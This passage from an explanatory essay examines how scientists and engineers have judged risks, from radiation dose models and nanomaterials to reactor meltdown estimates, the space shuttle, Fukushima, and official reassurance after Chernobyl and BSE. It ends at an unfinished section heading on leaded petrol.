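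A lot of money depends on the choice. US government auditors found that the estimated cost of a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, rose from $35 billion to over $1 trillion as the permitted dose fell from 100 millirem a year to less than 10.

The researchers surveyed two groups they expected to disagree. One was 872 scientists and engineers at four national laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos, which work on nuclear weapons. The other was 865 people with a master's degree or doctorate who belonged to the Action Network of the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which has publicised safety concerns about nuclear power. Just over half of those contacted in each group replied. Sandia paid for the data collection, and the UCS assisted.

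Respondents said which model they thought was most likely to be correct, and then which one the government should assume when it sets safety standards. The table shows the percentage who chose each.

| Model | Most likely: laboratories | Most likely: UCS | For standards: laboratories | For standards: UCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 70 | 48 | 28 | 16 |
| Linear no-threshold | 12 | 21 | 43 | 36 |
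| Supralinear | 3 | 10 | 17 | 36 |
| Don't know | 15 | 21 | 12 | 12 |

Many people in both groups wanted standards based on a model that assumed more danger than the one they believed. Among those who chose a model for both questions, 53 percent of the laboratory scientists and 50 percent of the UCS members shifted in this cautious direction. The figures are 43 and 37 percent if people who answered "don't know" are included. Fewer than 1 percent shifted the other way. The journal version, *Reconciling scientists' beliefs about radiation risks and social norms* (2007), describes the tendency as pervasive on both sides of the nuclear debate.

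A cautious shift isn't a bias. A scientist who gives the threshold model a 70 percent chance of being right, and the linear model 30 percent, can sensibly want standards that protect people either way. How much to spend on that protection is a question of values.

The two groups differed on the first question, which was purely scientific. Among those who chose a model, 83 percent of the laboratory scientists and 61 percent of the UCS members thought the threshold model most likely. The researchers analysed the causes of the cautious shift but not of this 22-point gap. The gap may partly reflect the scientists' fields, because life scientists made up 29 percent of the UCS group and only 4 percent of the laboratory group.

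In 2005 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the accumulated evidence had strengthened the case for the linear model, which neither group had favoured. Only 12 percent of the laboratory scientists and 21 percent of the UCS members had thought it most likely. If the committee was right, the laboratory scientists were wrong more often, but the most common error in both groups was underestimating the risk of low doses.

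### Which values went with caution

Some scientists who believed the threshold model wanted standards based on the supralinear one, the most cautious choice. Egalitarians were more likely to do this. The researchers measured egalitarianism by how much scientists agreed with several statements, such as one saying that taxes should fall more on corporations and the rich. Each extra point on the seven-point scale raised the odds of choosing the supralinear standard by about 35 percent. The average UCS member scored about 1.5 points higher than the average laboratory scientist, which made the odds about 55 percent higher.

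Younger scientists, life scientists and people who thought science advances by revolutions were also more likely to make the jump. People were less likely to make it if they accepted that society may impose risks on individuals, wanted experts to make technical decisions, or gave economic concerns more weight relative to the environment.

Values had less to do with the smaller step from the threshold model to the linear one, and egalitarianism didn't predict it. Older scientists and those who wanted experts to make technical decisions were less likely to take this step. Scientists with the most confidence in science as a way of understanding nature were slightly more likely to take it, perhaps because regulators have traditionally used the linear model.

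Left-right politics had a modest effect on its own, but it predicted neither shift once the researchers accounted for these other values. Sex and which of the two groups someone belonged to didn't predict the shifts either. All the characteristics together accounted for about 17 percent of the variation, on a rough statistical measure. Barke and colleagues took this as evidence against critics' view that political values overwhelm scientists' advice.

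The figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it applies only to the choice of a safety standard, where values have a legitimate place, and not to how far values influenced which model the scientists believed. We also cannot attribute the other 83 percent to evidence, since some of it will come from carelessness or different readings of the question.

### Men, women and the "white male effect"

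Barke, Jenkins-Smith and Slovic (1997), in *Risk Perceptions of Men and Women Scientists*, compared male and female scientists in Colorado and New Mexico. The women saw substantially more risk in nuclear technologies than the men did, including among physical scientists. Neither differences in scientific training nor attitudes to nature, technology or the ethics of imposing risk explained the gap. This is good evidence against the theory that women worry more about nuclear power because they know less science, but it doesn't show whether the men or the women judged the risk more accurately.

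The effects of sex and field added together. If women rated a risk 0.3 points higher than men in the same field, and life scientists rated it 0.4 points higher than physical scientists of the same sex, a female life scientist would rate it 0.7 points higher than a male physical scientist. So life scientists' greater worry wasn't simply due to more of them being women.

Research on the American public suggests that sex differences in risk judgments are not biological. *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks* (Flynn, Slovic and Mertz, 1994) reports the survey that identified a group of white men who saw unusually little risk. Respondents rated 25 hazards on a four-point scale. White women gave significantly higher ratings than white men on all 25, but nonwhite men and women differed significantly only on stress. A biological difference should appear in every race. However,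 the survey had only 214 nonwhite respondents, so it could have missed modest differences between nonwhite men and women.

On average, white men rated risks lower than white women, nonwhite women and nonwhite men did, a pattern known as the white male effect. Slovic attributes it to the low ratings of about 30 percent of white men. These men were better educated, richer and more conservative than other respondents. They were also more likely to trust government and industry to manage technology (48 percent against 31) and to oppose letting local residents close a nuclear plant they think is badly run (50 percent against 25).

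The way the researchers identified this group weakens the claim that it caused the effect. They started with the white man who had the lowest risk ratings and added the next lowest until the remaining white men had the same average as everyone else. The resulting group contained 246 of the 616 white men, or 40 percent rather than 30. The same procedure would find a calm minority in any group with a lower average, even if nearly everyone in it were slightly calmer than other people. Another 124 respondents, most of them white women, also scored below the highest scorer among the 246. The researchers compared the calm white men with all other respondents but not with these 124 alone, so trust in authority may go with low ratings regardless of race or sex.

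Flynn and colleagues suggested that white men see less risk because they control many technologies and benefit from them. Education, income and politics explained little of the effect. Kahan and colleagues report in *Culture and Identity‐Protective Cognition* that other researchers found that feelings of political power and confidence in government play a part, but that sex and race still predict risk ratings after accounting for them. A second national survey, by Finucane, Slovic and colleagues (2000) in *Gender, race, and perceived risk*, found that Asian men also saw certain risks much as white men did, according to Kahan and colleagues' draft article *Gender, Race, and Risk Perception*.

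Kahan's own explanation is that people dismiss dangers when taking them seriously would threaten their identity and status. He would therefore expect the calm white men, who tend to favour hierarchy and individualism, to worry about other dangers. The Cultural Cognition Project reports that they do, such as harm to society from high taxes on business. The 25 hazards in the 1994 survey were all technologies, personal habits or environmental conditions, so white men might have seemed more worried if the list had been different.

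### Developers and regulators of nanotechnology

Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2014), in *Scientists versus Regulators*, surveyed 404 American and Canadian specialists in nanomaterials, which are materials engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. Of these, 180 developed the materials, 121 studied their effects on health and the environment, and 103 worked for government as regulators or regulatory scientists. Among developers, 61 percent said that the benefits of nanotechnology overall greatly outweigh its risks, compared with 44 percent of the health and environment scientists and 28 percent of regulators. Regulators were also the most likely to say they didn't know.

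The experts then rated 14 uses of nanomaterials and ways of being exposed to them. Developers saw the least risk and regulators the most, but the groups largely agreed on which were riskier.

Role stopped predicting these ratings once the researchers accounted for sex, education, career stage, field and type of employer. But the survey included few people who shared a field and had different roles, so role may still matter. Among developers, 85 percent were purely physical scientists, compared with 6 percent of regulators. Only 23 percent of those contacted replied, which makes small differences even harder to interpret.

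The best predictor of how risky an expert rated nanomaterials was how risky they rated ten other things, including nuclear power, vaccines and mobile phones. Some experts evidently see more danger everywhere, or use higher numbers for the same danger. Women rated the risk of nanomaterials higher than men did, but this difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for attitudes to regulation and ratings of other technologies. This sex difference therefore seems easier to explain than the one among nuclear scientists.

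Politics may affect what scientists want done about a risk more than how large they think it is. Social and political values didn't predict risk ratings in the survey by Beaudrie and colleagues. ASU News' *Scientists, public differ on nanotechnology regulation views* describes another survey, in which economically conservative nanoscientists were less likely to support regulation. A scientist can agree with colleagues about the danger and still oppose regulation because of its cost.

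Dietram Scheufele, who worked on the survey of nanoscientists, thought the political divide had more to do with the lack of conclusive data than with the scientists themselves. If he is right, the divide should narrow as evidence accumulates. Researchers could check this by surveying the same scientists again after major toxicity studies.

### Four causes of an affiliation effect

Toxicologists, nuclear scientists and employees of AI laboratories could judge risks differently from outsiders for four reasons. They may choose employers who already share their views, their colleagues may persuade them, their jobs may give them information that outsiders lack, or their pay may give them a motive to see less danger. The reason matters because better information is grounds for trusting a group's judgment more, while a financial motive is grounds for trusting it less.

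Pay is a poor explanation for the UCS members' views on radiation, since they had joined a network rather than taken a job. They may well have joined because they were already worried. Barke and colleagues mention this possibility, along with the influence of peers and the interests of organisations, but they couldn't distinguish between these explanations with one survey.

Following the same people over time would help separate the influence of a job from differences in who takes it. Suppose researchers ask chemistry students whether a certain solvent is dangerous. At graduation, 50 percent of those who will work in universities say yes, as do 40 percent of those who will work for the solvent's manufacturer. Five years later the figures are 50 and 25 percent. Ten points of the 25-point gap existed before anyone started work, so they must come from who chose to work for the company or whom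 it chose to hire, while the other 15 points developed on the job.

The researchers could then show both groups the company's unpublished safety tests. If the gap shrank to 15 points, information would explain about 10 points of the original gap. To separate persuasion from pay, they could ask about a similar solvent that only a rival company makes. The chemists have no financial reason to play down its dangers, but if colleagues had persuaded them that solvents are generally safe, they would worry less about this one too. The researchers could also ask again after some of the chemists leave the company. Chemists who had played down the danger because of their salary should then rate it higher, though those who sincerely believed the solvent was safe may not.

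In the nanotechnology survey, *Expert Views on Regulatory Preparedness for Managing the Risks of Nanotechnologies*, Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues (2013) found that regulators rated American agencies as less prepared to control the risks than the other experts did. Simple loyalty to an employer would have produced the opposite. Regulators may know more about their agencies' weaknesses, but self-interest could also explain their ratings, because an agency that seems unprepared has a stronger case for a larger budget. The direction of the difference alone doesn't show whether knowledge or self-interest explains it.

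Research on industry funding provides stronger evidence that scientists' conclusions are correlated with their financial ties. In a 1998 *JAMA* article, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Of the 31 reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it isn't, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the reviews didn't explain the difference. Private information probably doesn't explain it either, because reviewers on both sides could read the same published studies.

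The gap is usually smaller in medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions when the manufacturer had sponsored them. A sponsor can achieve this without the scientists being dishonest, for instance by testing a new drug against a weak competitor.

Neither finding shows that payment changed anyone's mind. A tobacco company could have chosen to pay scientists who already doubted that second-hand smoke was harmful. Comparing what the same scientists wrote before and after their first payment would help settle this. If their conclusions hadn't changed, the company had probably chosen people who agreed with it. Even then, the number of reassuring reviews would be a misleading measure of scientific opinion, because the company's money would have helped one side publish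 more.

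## How far wrong have engineers been about rare disasters?

Surveys can show that scientists disagree about a risk, but they usually can't show which scientists are right. Engineers' estimates of the chance of a reactor meltdown or rocket explosion are easier to check, because some of these accidents have since happened.

Engineers had almost no records of such disasters when they made these estimates. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the chance of a reactor accident that could kill 3,400 people at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the 1960s it asked Brookhaven National Laboratory to calculate a probability. Hellström (1998) reports in *Science-Policy Interaction,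 Constitutive Policy Making and Risk* that the laboratory refused because it had too little data, and argued that only "fringe members of the statistical community" would attempt it.

### Fault trees and shared causes

Probabilistic risk assessment gets around the lack of data by breaking a disaster into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Engineers draw a fault tree, which starts with the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it. If several failures have to happen together, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If any one failure would be enough, they add the probabilities, which is a good approximation when the probabilities are small.

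Suppose a reactor overheats only if both of its cooling pumps fail, and each pump has failed 1 time in 1,000 when needed. If the failures are independent, both pumps will fail together 1 time in 1,000,000.

Now suppose both pumps are in the same basement, and that 1 time in 10,000 a flood has disabled both when they are needed. The chance that both fail is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher than if they could only fail independently. The danger would be hard to notice in either pump's records, because floods would cause only a tenth of its failures. With a third pump in the same basement, the chance of all three failing independently would be 1 in a billion, but the reactor would still overheat about 1 time in 10,000 because a flood would disable all three.

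Engineers call this a common-cause failure. They can include it in a fault tree only if they think of the flood and have some idea of how often it happens.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first full assessment of this kind for reactors, the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400). Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a team of about 60 people, who worked on it for three years. They estimated that a reactor's core had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting in each year of operation. They thought this estimate could be wrong by a factor of about five either way, which gives a range from 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 100,000.

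Rasmussen's team expected most meltdowns to do little harm outside the plant, with less than one death in the most likely case. They put the chance of an accident quickly killing 1,000 or more people at 1 in 100 million per reactor-year. For 100 reactors, that is 1 in a million a year, about the same as the chance of a meteorite killing as many Americans. This comparison left out delayed deaths, though elsewhere in the summary the team estimated that an accident with a 1 in a million chance per reactor-year could cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades.

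The team conceded that they couldn't prove they had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. An NRC history says the summary presented the low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

After heavy criticism of the study, the NRC asked the physicist Harold Lewis to chair a review by a group that included both critics and defenders. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but not of how Rasmussen's team had used it. They couldn't tell whether the figure of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low. The team had probably given operators too little credit for improvising in an emergency, which would make the figure too high, and had dealt poorly with failures with a common cause, which would make it too low.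 The reviewers were certain that the team had understated the uncertainty, but couldn't say by how much. Lewis agreed on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, that the study's findings might be right but that there was no way to tell.

Reactors like those in the study had run for a few hundred reactor-years without a meltdown, which is enough to rule out a rate much above 1 in 100 per reactor-year. Frank von Hippel, one of the reviewers, doubted that fault trees could ever justify great confidence that the true rate was far lower.

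The reviewers' best example of a common cause was a fire in March 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, which began when a worker used a candle to look for air leaks. It burned through cables and disabled several safety systems that were supposed to be independent, partly because the plant had broken the rules on keeping cables apart. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all 11 valves that relieved pressure in the reactor, and were topping up its water with a pump meant for another purpose. They repaired the valves in time. (The Union of Concerned Scientists complains that risk assessments assume plants always follow safety rules, though plants report more than a thousand violations a year.)

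Fire had not stood out in the study as an important cause of meltdowns. Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the Browns Ferry fire in an appendix and put the chance that it would have melted the core at 1 in 300. They treated the failure of the last four valves as random, but the valves had stopped working because their shared tank of compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one tank of petrol would have a 15 percent chance of going 500 miles on the next.

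The nuclear industry's analysts thought the study had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* concluded that the average risk figure was most likely 12 times too high, but that the error bars were 13 times too small. A meltdown rate 12 times lower would be 1 in 240,000 per reactor-year.

### Three Mile Island

In March 1979, six months after Lewis and colleagues reported, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve that had opened to relieve pressure failed to close, and cooling water escaped. A presidential commission found that a control-room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, not that it had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling. The commission concluded that they had turned what should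 have been a minor incident into a serious accident.

Rasmussen's team had been right about the kind of accident to expect. They had concluded that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and routine disturbances that force a reactor to shut down. The accident at Three Mile Island involved all of these. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC wasn't paying enough attention to such causes.

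The accident also supported the team's view that a typical meltdown would kill few people or none. If anything, they had been too pessimistic about what would happen after the fuel melted, because they expected it to eventually melt through the floor of the containment building. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the commission, argued in *Supplemental View* that the containment would have protected the public even in a full meltdown. The steel vessel around the core held even though about half the core melted, which engineers discovered when they got a camera into the reactor years later.

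On the other hand, Lewis and colleagues had thought that the study underrated operators' ability to rescue a failing reactor. Operators had done so at Browns Ferry, but those at Three Mile Island made the accident much worse.

The accident was weak evidence against the figure of 1 in 20,000, because one early accident could have been bad luck. By then American commercial reactors had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years. The chance of a meltdown in that time was about 2 percent if the figure was right, and about 11 percent at the top of the team's range, 1 in 4,000.

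### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up soon after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

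NASA flew 135 shuttle missions before it retired the fleet in 2011. It lost *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*, or one shuttle in about 68 flights. The chance of losing at least two shuttles in 135 flights was about 39 percent if the engineers were right and about 1 in a million if the managers were right.

The managers also had records that should have worried them. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design and that exceptional care might get the rate below 1 in 100. Each shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials replied that the flights Ullian counted had carried no crew, and that with a crew aboard the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman questioned whether they meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it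 ought to be close to 1.

*Challenger* broke up because hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid-fuel rockets. After earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had eaten into some of the rubber rings that sealed these joints, in one case to a third of the ring's radius. Officials said this left "a safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had never meant them to erode, so the damage was a sign that nobody understood how the rings behaved. He said a safe flight with a damaged ring was no more reassuring than surviving the first shot in Russian roulette. NASA later made a similar mistake with *Columbia*. Pieces of foam had hit shuttles during earlier launches without causing a disaster, and managers came to treat the strikes as routine.

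Engineers' estimates also differed too much for all of them to be realistic. Engineers at the company that built the shuttle's main engines put the chance that the engines would cause a mission to fail at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers put it at 1 in 300, and an independent consultant put it at 1 or 2 in 100. Managers again said 1 in 100,000. No shuttle was lost to an engine failure in 135 flights. Even at 1 in 300, the chance of that was 64 percent, so the record doesn't show whether the builders or NASA's engineers were closer to the truth. It counts slightly against the consultant, who was the most worried, because at 2 in 100 the chance of no loss would have been only about 7 percent.

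### Fukushima

Lewis and colleagues listed floods and tsunamis among common causes in 1978. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded the site. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres and later raised the figure to 6.1 metres, but the water reached 14 to 15 metres. Most of the emergency generators and electrical switchgear were in basements, like the pumps in the example above. Only one of the site's 13 emergency generators kept supplying power, and three reactors melted down.

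A 2012 investigation by a commission of Japan's parliament and a 2015 report by the International Atomic Energy Agency describe how TEPCO had set warnings aside. In 2002 a Japanese government body concluded that an earthquake that could cause a large tsunami might happen anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast. It put the chance of one near any particular stretch, including Fukushima's, at about 6 percent in 30 years, or 1 in 500 a year. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used this work to calculate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers doubted that the scenario was realistic, asked a civil engineering society to study it further and postponed any new defences. TEPCO also knew that geologists had found traces of a huge tsunami from the year 869. It told the regulator about the 15.7-metre figure four days before the disaster.

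These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they did at the time. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 assessment, and the 2011 earthquake was much larger than the one TEPCO's engineers had modelled, so their calculation came close partly by luck. But even if TEPCO's managers had given the 2002 assessment only a 10 percent chance of being right, that alone would have implied a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of a wave that would swamp the plant, four times the rate at which Rasmussen's team expected meltdowns from all causes combined.

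### Counting meltdowns

Famous disasters are a biased sample, because people rarely write reports on estimates that turned out to be right. A fairer test is to compare the number of meltdowns with the total years that reactors have run.

Commercial reactors worldwide have now run for about 20,000 reactor-years. At a rate of 1 meltdown per 20,000 reactor-years, there should have been about one. There have been at least five: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986 and three at Fukushima. That is a rate of 1 in 4,000, at the top of the range Rasmussen's team gave.

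However, the team studied only American light-water reactors, which use ordinary water for cooling. Chernobyl had a very different design and no full containment building. Some critics would also count smaller accidents in which only part of the fuel melted, such as those at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, though none of these happened in a light-water reactor either. The table shows how much the choice of accidents matters, using rounded figures for reactor-years.

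| What one counts | Meltdowns | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Expected at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 0.25 |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, by accident | 2 | 15,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 0.75 |
| Light-water reactors worldwide, by reactor | 4 | 15,000 | 1 in 3,750 | 0.75 |
| All power reactors, by reactor | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 |
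| The same, plus Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent | 8 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 | 1 |

Every version gives a rate between about three and eight times as high as 1 in 20,000. Whether chance could explain this depends mostly on how one counts Fukushima. If 0.75 accidents were expected, there was a 17 percent chance of two or more. If the three reactors at Fukushima had melted independently, the chance of four or more meltdowns would be only 0.7 percent. But the same wave caused all three meltdowns, so it is fairer to count accidents.

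The record therefore suggests, but doesn't prove, that the figure of 1 in 20,000 was too low. It is much stronger evidence against the industry's suggestion that the study's figure was 12 times too high. If the true figure had been 1 in 240,000, the chance of two or more accidents in light-water reactors would have been about 1 in 500.

An average over half a century may also be a poor guide to today's reactors, since engineers have fixed many of the faults these accidents revealed. Rasmussen's team warned against applying their figure to later designs, which they expected to be safer. Later analysts have been more cautious about very small estimates. In a study of five American plants, the NRC reported types of failure that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognised, and advised treating estimates below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year with caution.

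### Missing branches and narrow ranges

Experiments suggest that experts make such mistakes because they overlook missing causes. When researchers removed half the branches from a diagram of car faults, even experienced mechanics barely noticed that anything was missing. An engineer who leaves a branch off a fault tree is treating its probability as zero.

A missing branch doesn't always matter much. If an engineer overlooks half the ways a core could melt, and they are about as likely as the ones she includes, her estimate will be too low by only a factor of two. To be wrong by a factor of a hundred, she has to miss something much more likely than everything on her tree combined. Common causes, such as the flood that reaches both pumps, are especially dangerous because they can be that likely.

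Experts also give ranges that are too narrow. *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions* (Cole and Withey, 1981) describes a review that found this to be the most common error in judging uncertainty. Studies of whether expertise helps had given mixed results, though weather forecasters did better than most people. If the seven geotechnical engineers who misjudged the embankment had made independent errors, the chance of all seven 50 percent ranges missing would have been only 1 in 128. But they had probably learned from similar textbooks and similar embankments, so experts who agree can fail from a common cause too.

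Physicists, too, have understated the uncertainty in even their most careful measurements. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1986 that this had happened repeatedly with the constants of nature. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge gave the speed of light as 299,776 kilometres per second, plus or minus 4. The true figure is about 16 higher. Physicists made these errors even though they get much better feedback than reactor engineers, since others repeat their measurements with better instruments.

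### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, proposed a way to allow for mistakes an expert hasn't noticed. A calculated probability of disaster assumes that the calculation is sound. To get the actual probability, one has to add the chance of disaster if it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. The expert reports P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the argument is sound.

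Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does, the overall chance is about 1 in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

For larger probabilities, the correction is usually smaller. Suppose someone in 1975 thought there was a 10 percent chance that the Reactor Safety Study was badly flawed, and that the true meltdown rate was 1 in 1,000 if it was. The formula gives 0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.1 × 1/1,000, or about 1 in 6,900. That is about three times the study's figure of 1 in 20,000 and close to the observed rate for light-water accidents in the table. These inputs are invented, and other reasonable ones would give a different answer.

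Serious flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would face retraction if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, in which American weapon designers expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Their calculations had left out a reaction involving lithium-7 that supplied most of the energy. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

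Their main example is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. Physicists had put the chance that a collider at Brookhaven would create a dangerous form of matter at less than 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, far larger than the risk it was supposed to rule out. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. It relied on the fact that the Earth had survived, but nobody would be around to observe this if the Earth had been destroyed. When they corrected for this, they got an even smaller figure, less than 1 in a trillion per year, which supported the physicists' conclusion even though the original argument was flawed.

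The formula's weak point is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. There is seldom any record to base it on. If that chance is 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 1,000, the correction in the first example disappears. They reply that anyone who uses such a small number needs a separate argument for it. They also deny that their method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. Nobody knows how dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so.

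A second, independent argument helps in the same way as a second pump. Physicists who assessed the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate. They added that if such black holes lasted and were dangerous, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. Both arguments would have to fail for the danger to be real. As with the pumps, this is less reassuring if one mistake about physics could make both fail. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of these physicists, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 10^-40, though it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure they had made no mistake.

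### Accidents and deaths

Defenders of nuclear power can accept that meltdowns have been more frequent than Rasmussen's team expected and still say that the technology is safe, because a meltdown doesn't necessarily kill many people. Three Mile Island killed nobody directly. At Chernobyl, about 30 people died from the explosion and acute radiation sickness, and the World Health Organization has estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die of cancer caused by the radiation. At Fukushima, Japan's government has attributed one death to radiation, and about 2,300 people died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath.

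Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power has caused about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including Chernobyl and Fukushima. Her figures are about 3 for gas and 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution. The nuclear figure depends on how many cancer deaths one attributes to Chernobyl. Some critics of the official estimates have put the eventual toll at up to 60,000. Nuclear plants have generated about 100,000 terawatt-hours in total, so 60,000 deaths would add about 0.6 per terawatt-hour, which still leaves nuclear power well below gas.

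So the experts who ranked nuclear power as a fairly small cause of death in 1979 were roughly right, even though engineers had probably underestimated how often reactors would melt down. But three accidents are too few to show how bad the worst one could be, and an average like Ritchie's would also have made nuclear power look very safe the day before Chernobyl.

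## How often did official reassurance, or public alarm, prove wrong?

Nobody has counted how often official statements about danger proved wrong, as researchers have counted meltdowns per year of reactor operation, so most of the evidence comes from inquiries into cases that went badly. One of these cases began in May 1986, when thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the hills of Britain.

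### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

British scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria, in north-west England, and north Wales, but expected to lift the ban in three weeks. Nisbet (2026) explains this estimate in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. Some Cumbrian lamb contained 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, against a limit of 1,000, and a lamb loses half its caesium about every 12 days. If it took in no more, a lamb at 1,500 would be under the limit within about a week, and one at 3,000 would take 19 days.

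The lambs did take in more caesium. The scientists had relied on studies of lowland clay, which binds caesium so that plants can't absorb it. In the acid, peaty soil of the hills, the caesium stayed mobile, so new grass absorbed it and the lambs ate it again. In July the government extended the ban indefinitely. The restrictions initially affected more than 4 million sheep, and the last restrictions ended in June 2012.

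*Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, reports interviews with Cumbrian farmers, who knew things the scientists didn't. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer, but hill farms have little of it, and one farmer said it would become a desert in days. Scientists also fenced sheep into plots to test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium. Farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would lose condition in the plots, and the scientists abandoned the experiment for that reason.

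Many farmers also suspected that the caesium came from Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious fire in 1957. Scientists replied that the mixture of caesium isotopes clearly showed that it came from Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half did, and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers were partly right, though some of their evidence was weak, such as one farmer's observation that the contamination was worst where steam from the plant's cooling towers met the hills.

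The scientists themselves made the main error here. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known the caesium would persist and had warned the government. If so, the government's advisers also ignored colleagues who knew better. But the reassurance about health has held up better than the forecast. Nisbet reports that, based on surveys in 2010 and 2011, the most exposed consumers would receive an estimated 0.21 millisieverts a year at most if the government lifted every restriction. The usual limit for the public is 1 millisievert a year.

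### Mad cow disease

British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in November 1986. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged BSE most unlikely to affect human health. Its members reasoned largely from scrapie, a similar disease of sheep, because people had apparently eaten infected sheep for two centuries without harm. They added that if they were wrong, "the implications would be extremely serious".

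Ministers repeated the first part of this and mostly left out the second. In May 1990 vets reported that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. Scrapie wasn't known to infect cats, so the cat's death was a reason to doubt that BSE would behave like scrapie. Some schools stopped serving beef. The government's chief medical officer said everyone could eat beef safely, and the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras. In March 1996 the government announced that BSE was the most likely cause of a new human disease, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD).

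Lord Phillips, a judge who led a public inquiry, concluded in 2000 that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote, but that its campaign of reassurance had been a mistake. For years, officials had cited the working party's provisional opinion as if it were scientific proof. They had also failed to make the possible danger clear to the people who enforced the rules on removing infectious parts from carcasses. In 1995, inspectors found slaughterhouses leaving pieces of spinal cord behind.

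"Remote" could describe either the chance that BSE could infect people at all or one person's risk of dying from it. The working party were judging the first, and BSE could infect people. But vCJD has killed 178 people in Britain, according to Nisbet, or about 1 in 320,000 of the population, so someone who went on eating beef in 1990 did run only a remote risk of dying from it. Nobody knew that at the time, or for several years afterwards. In 2000, Azra Ghani and colleagues calculated in *Nature* that the deaths so far were consistent with an eventual total of between 63 and 136,000 cases.

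### Leaded petrol

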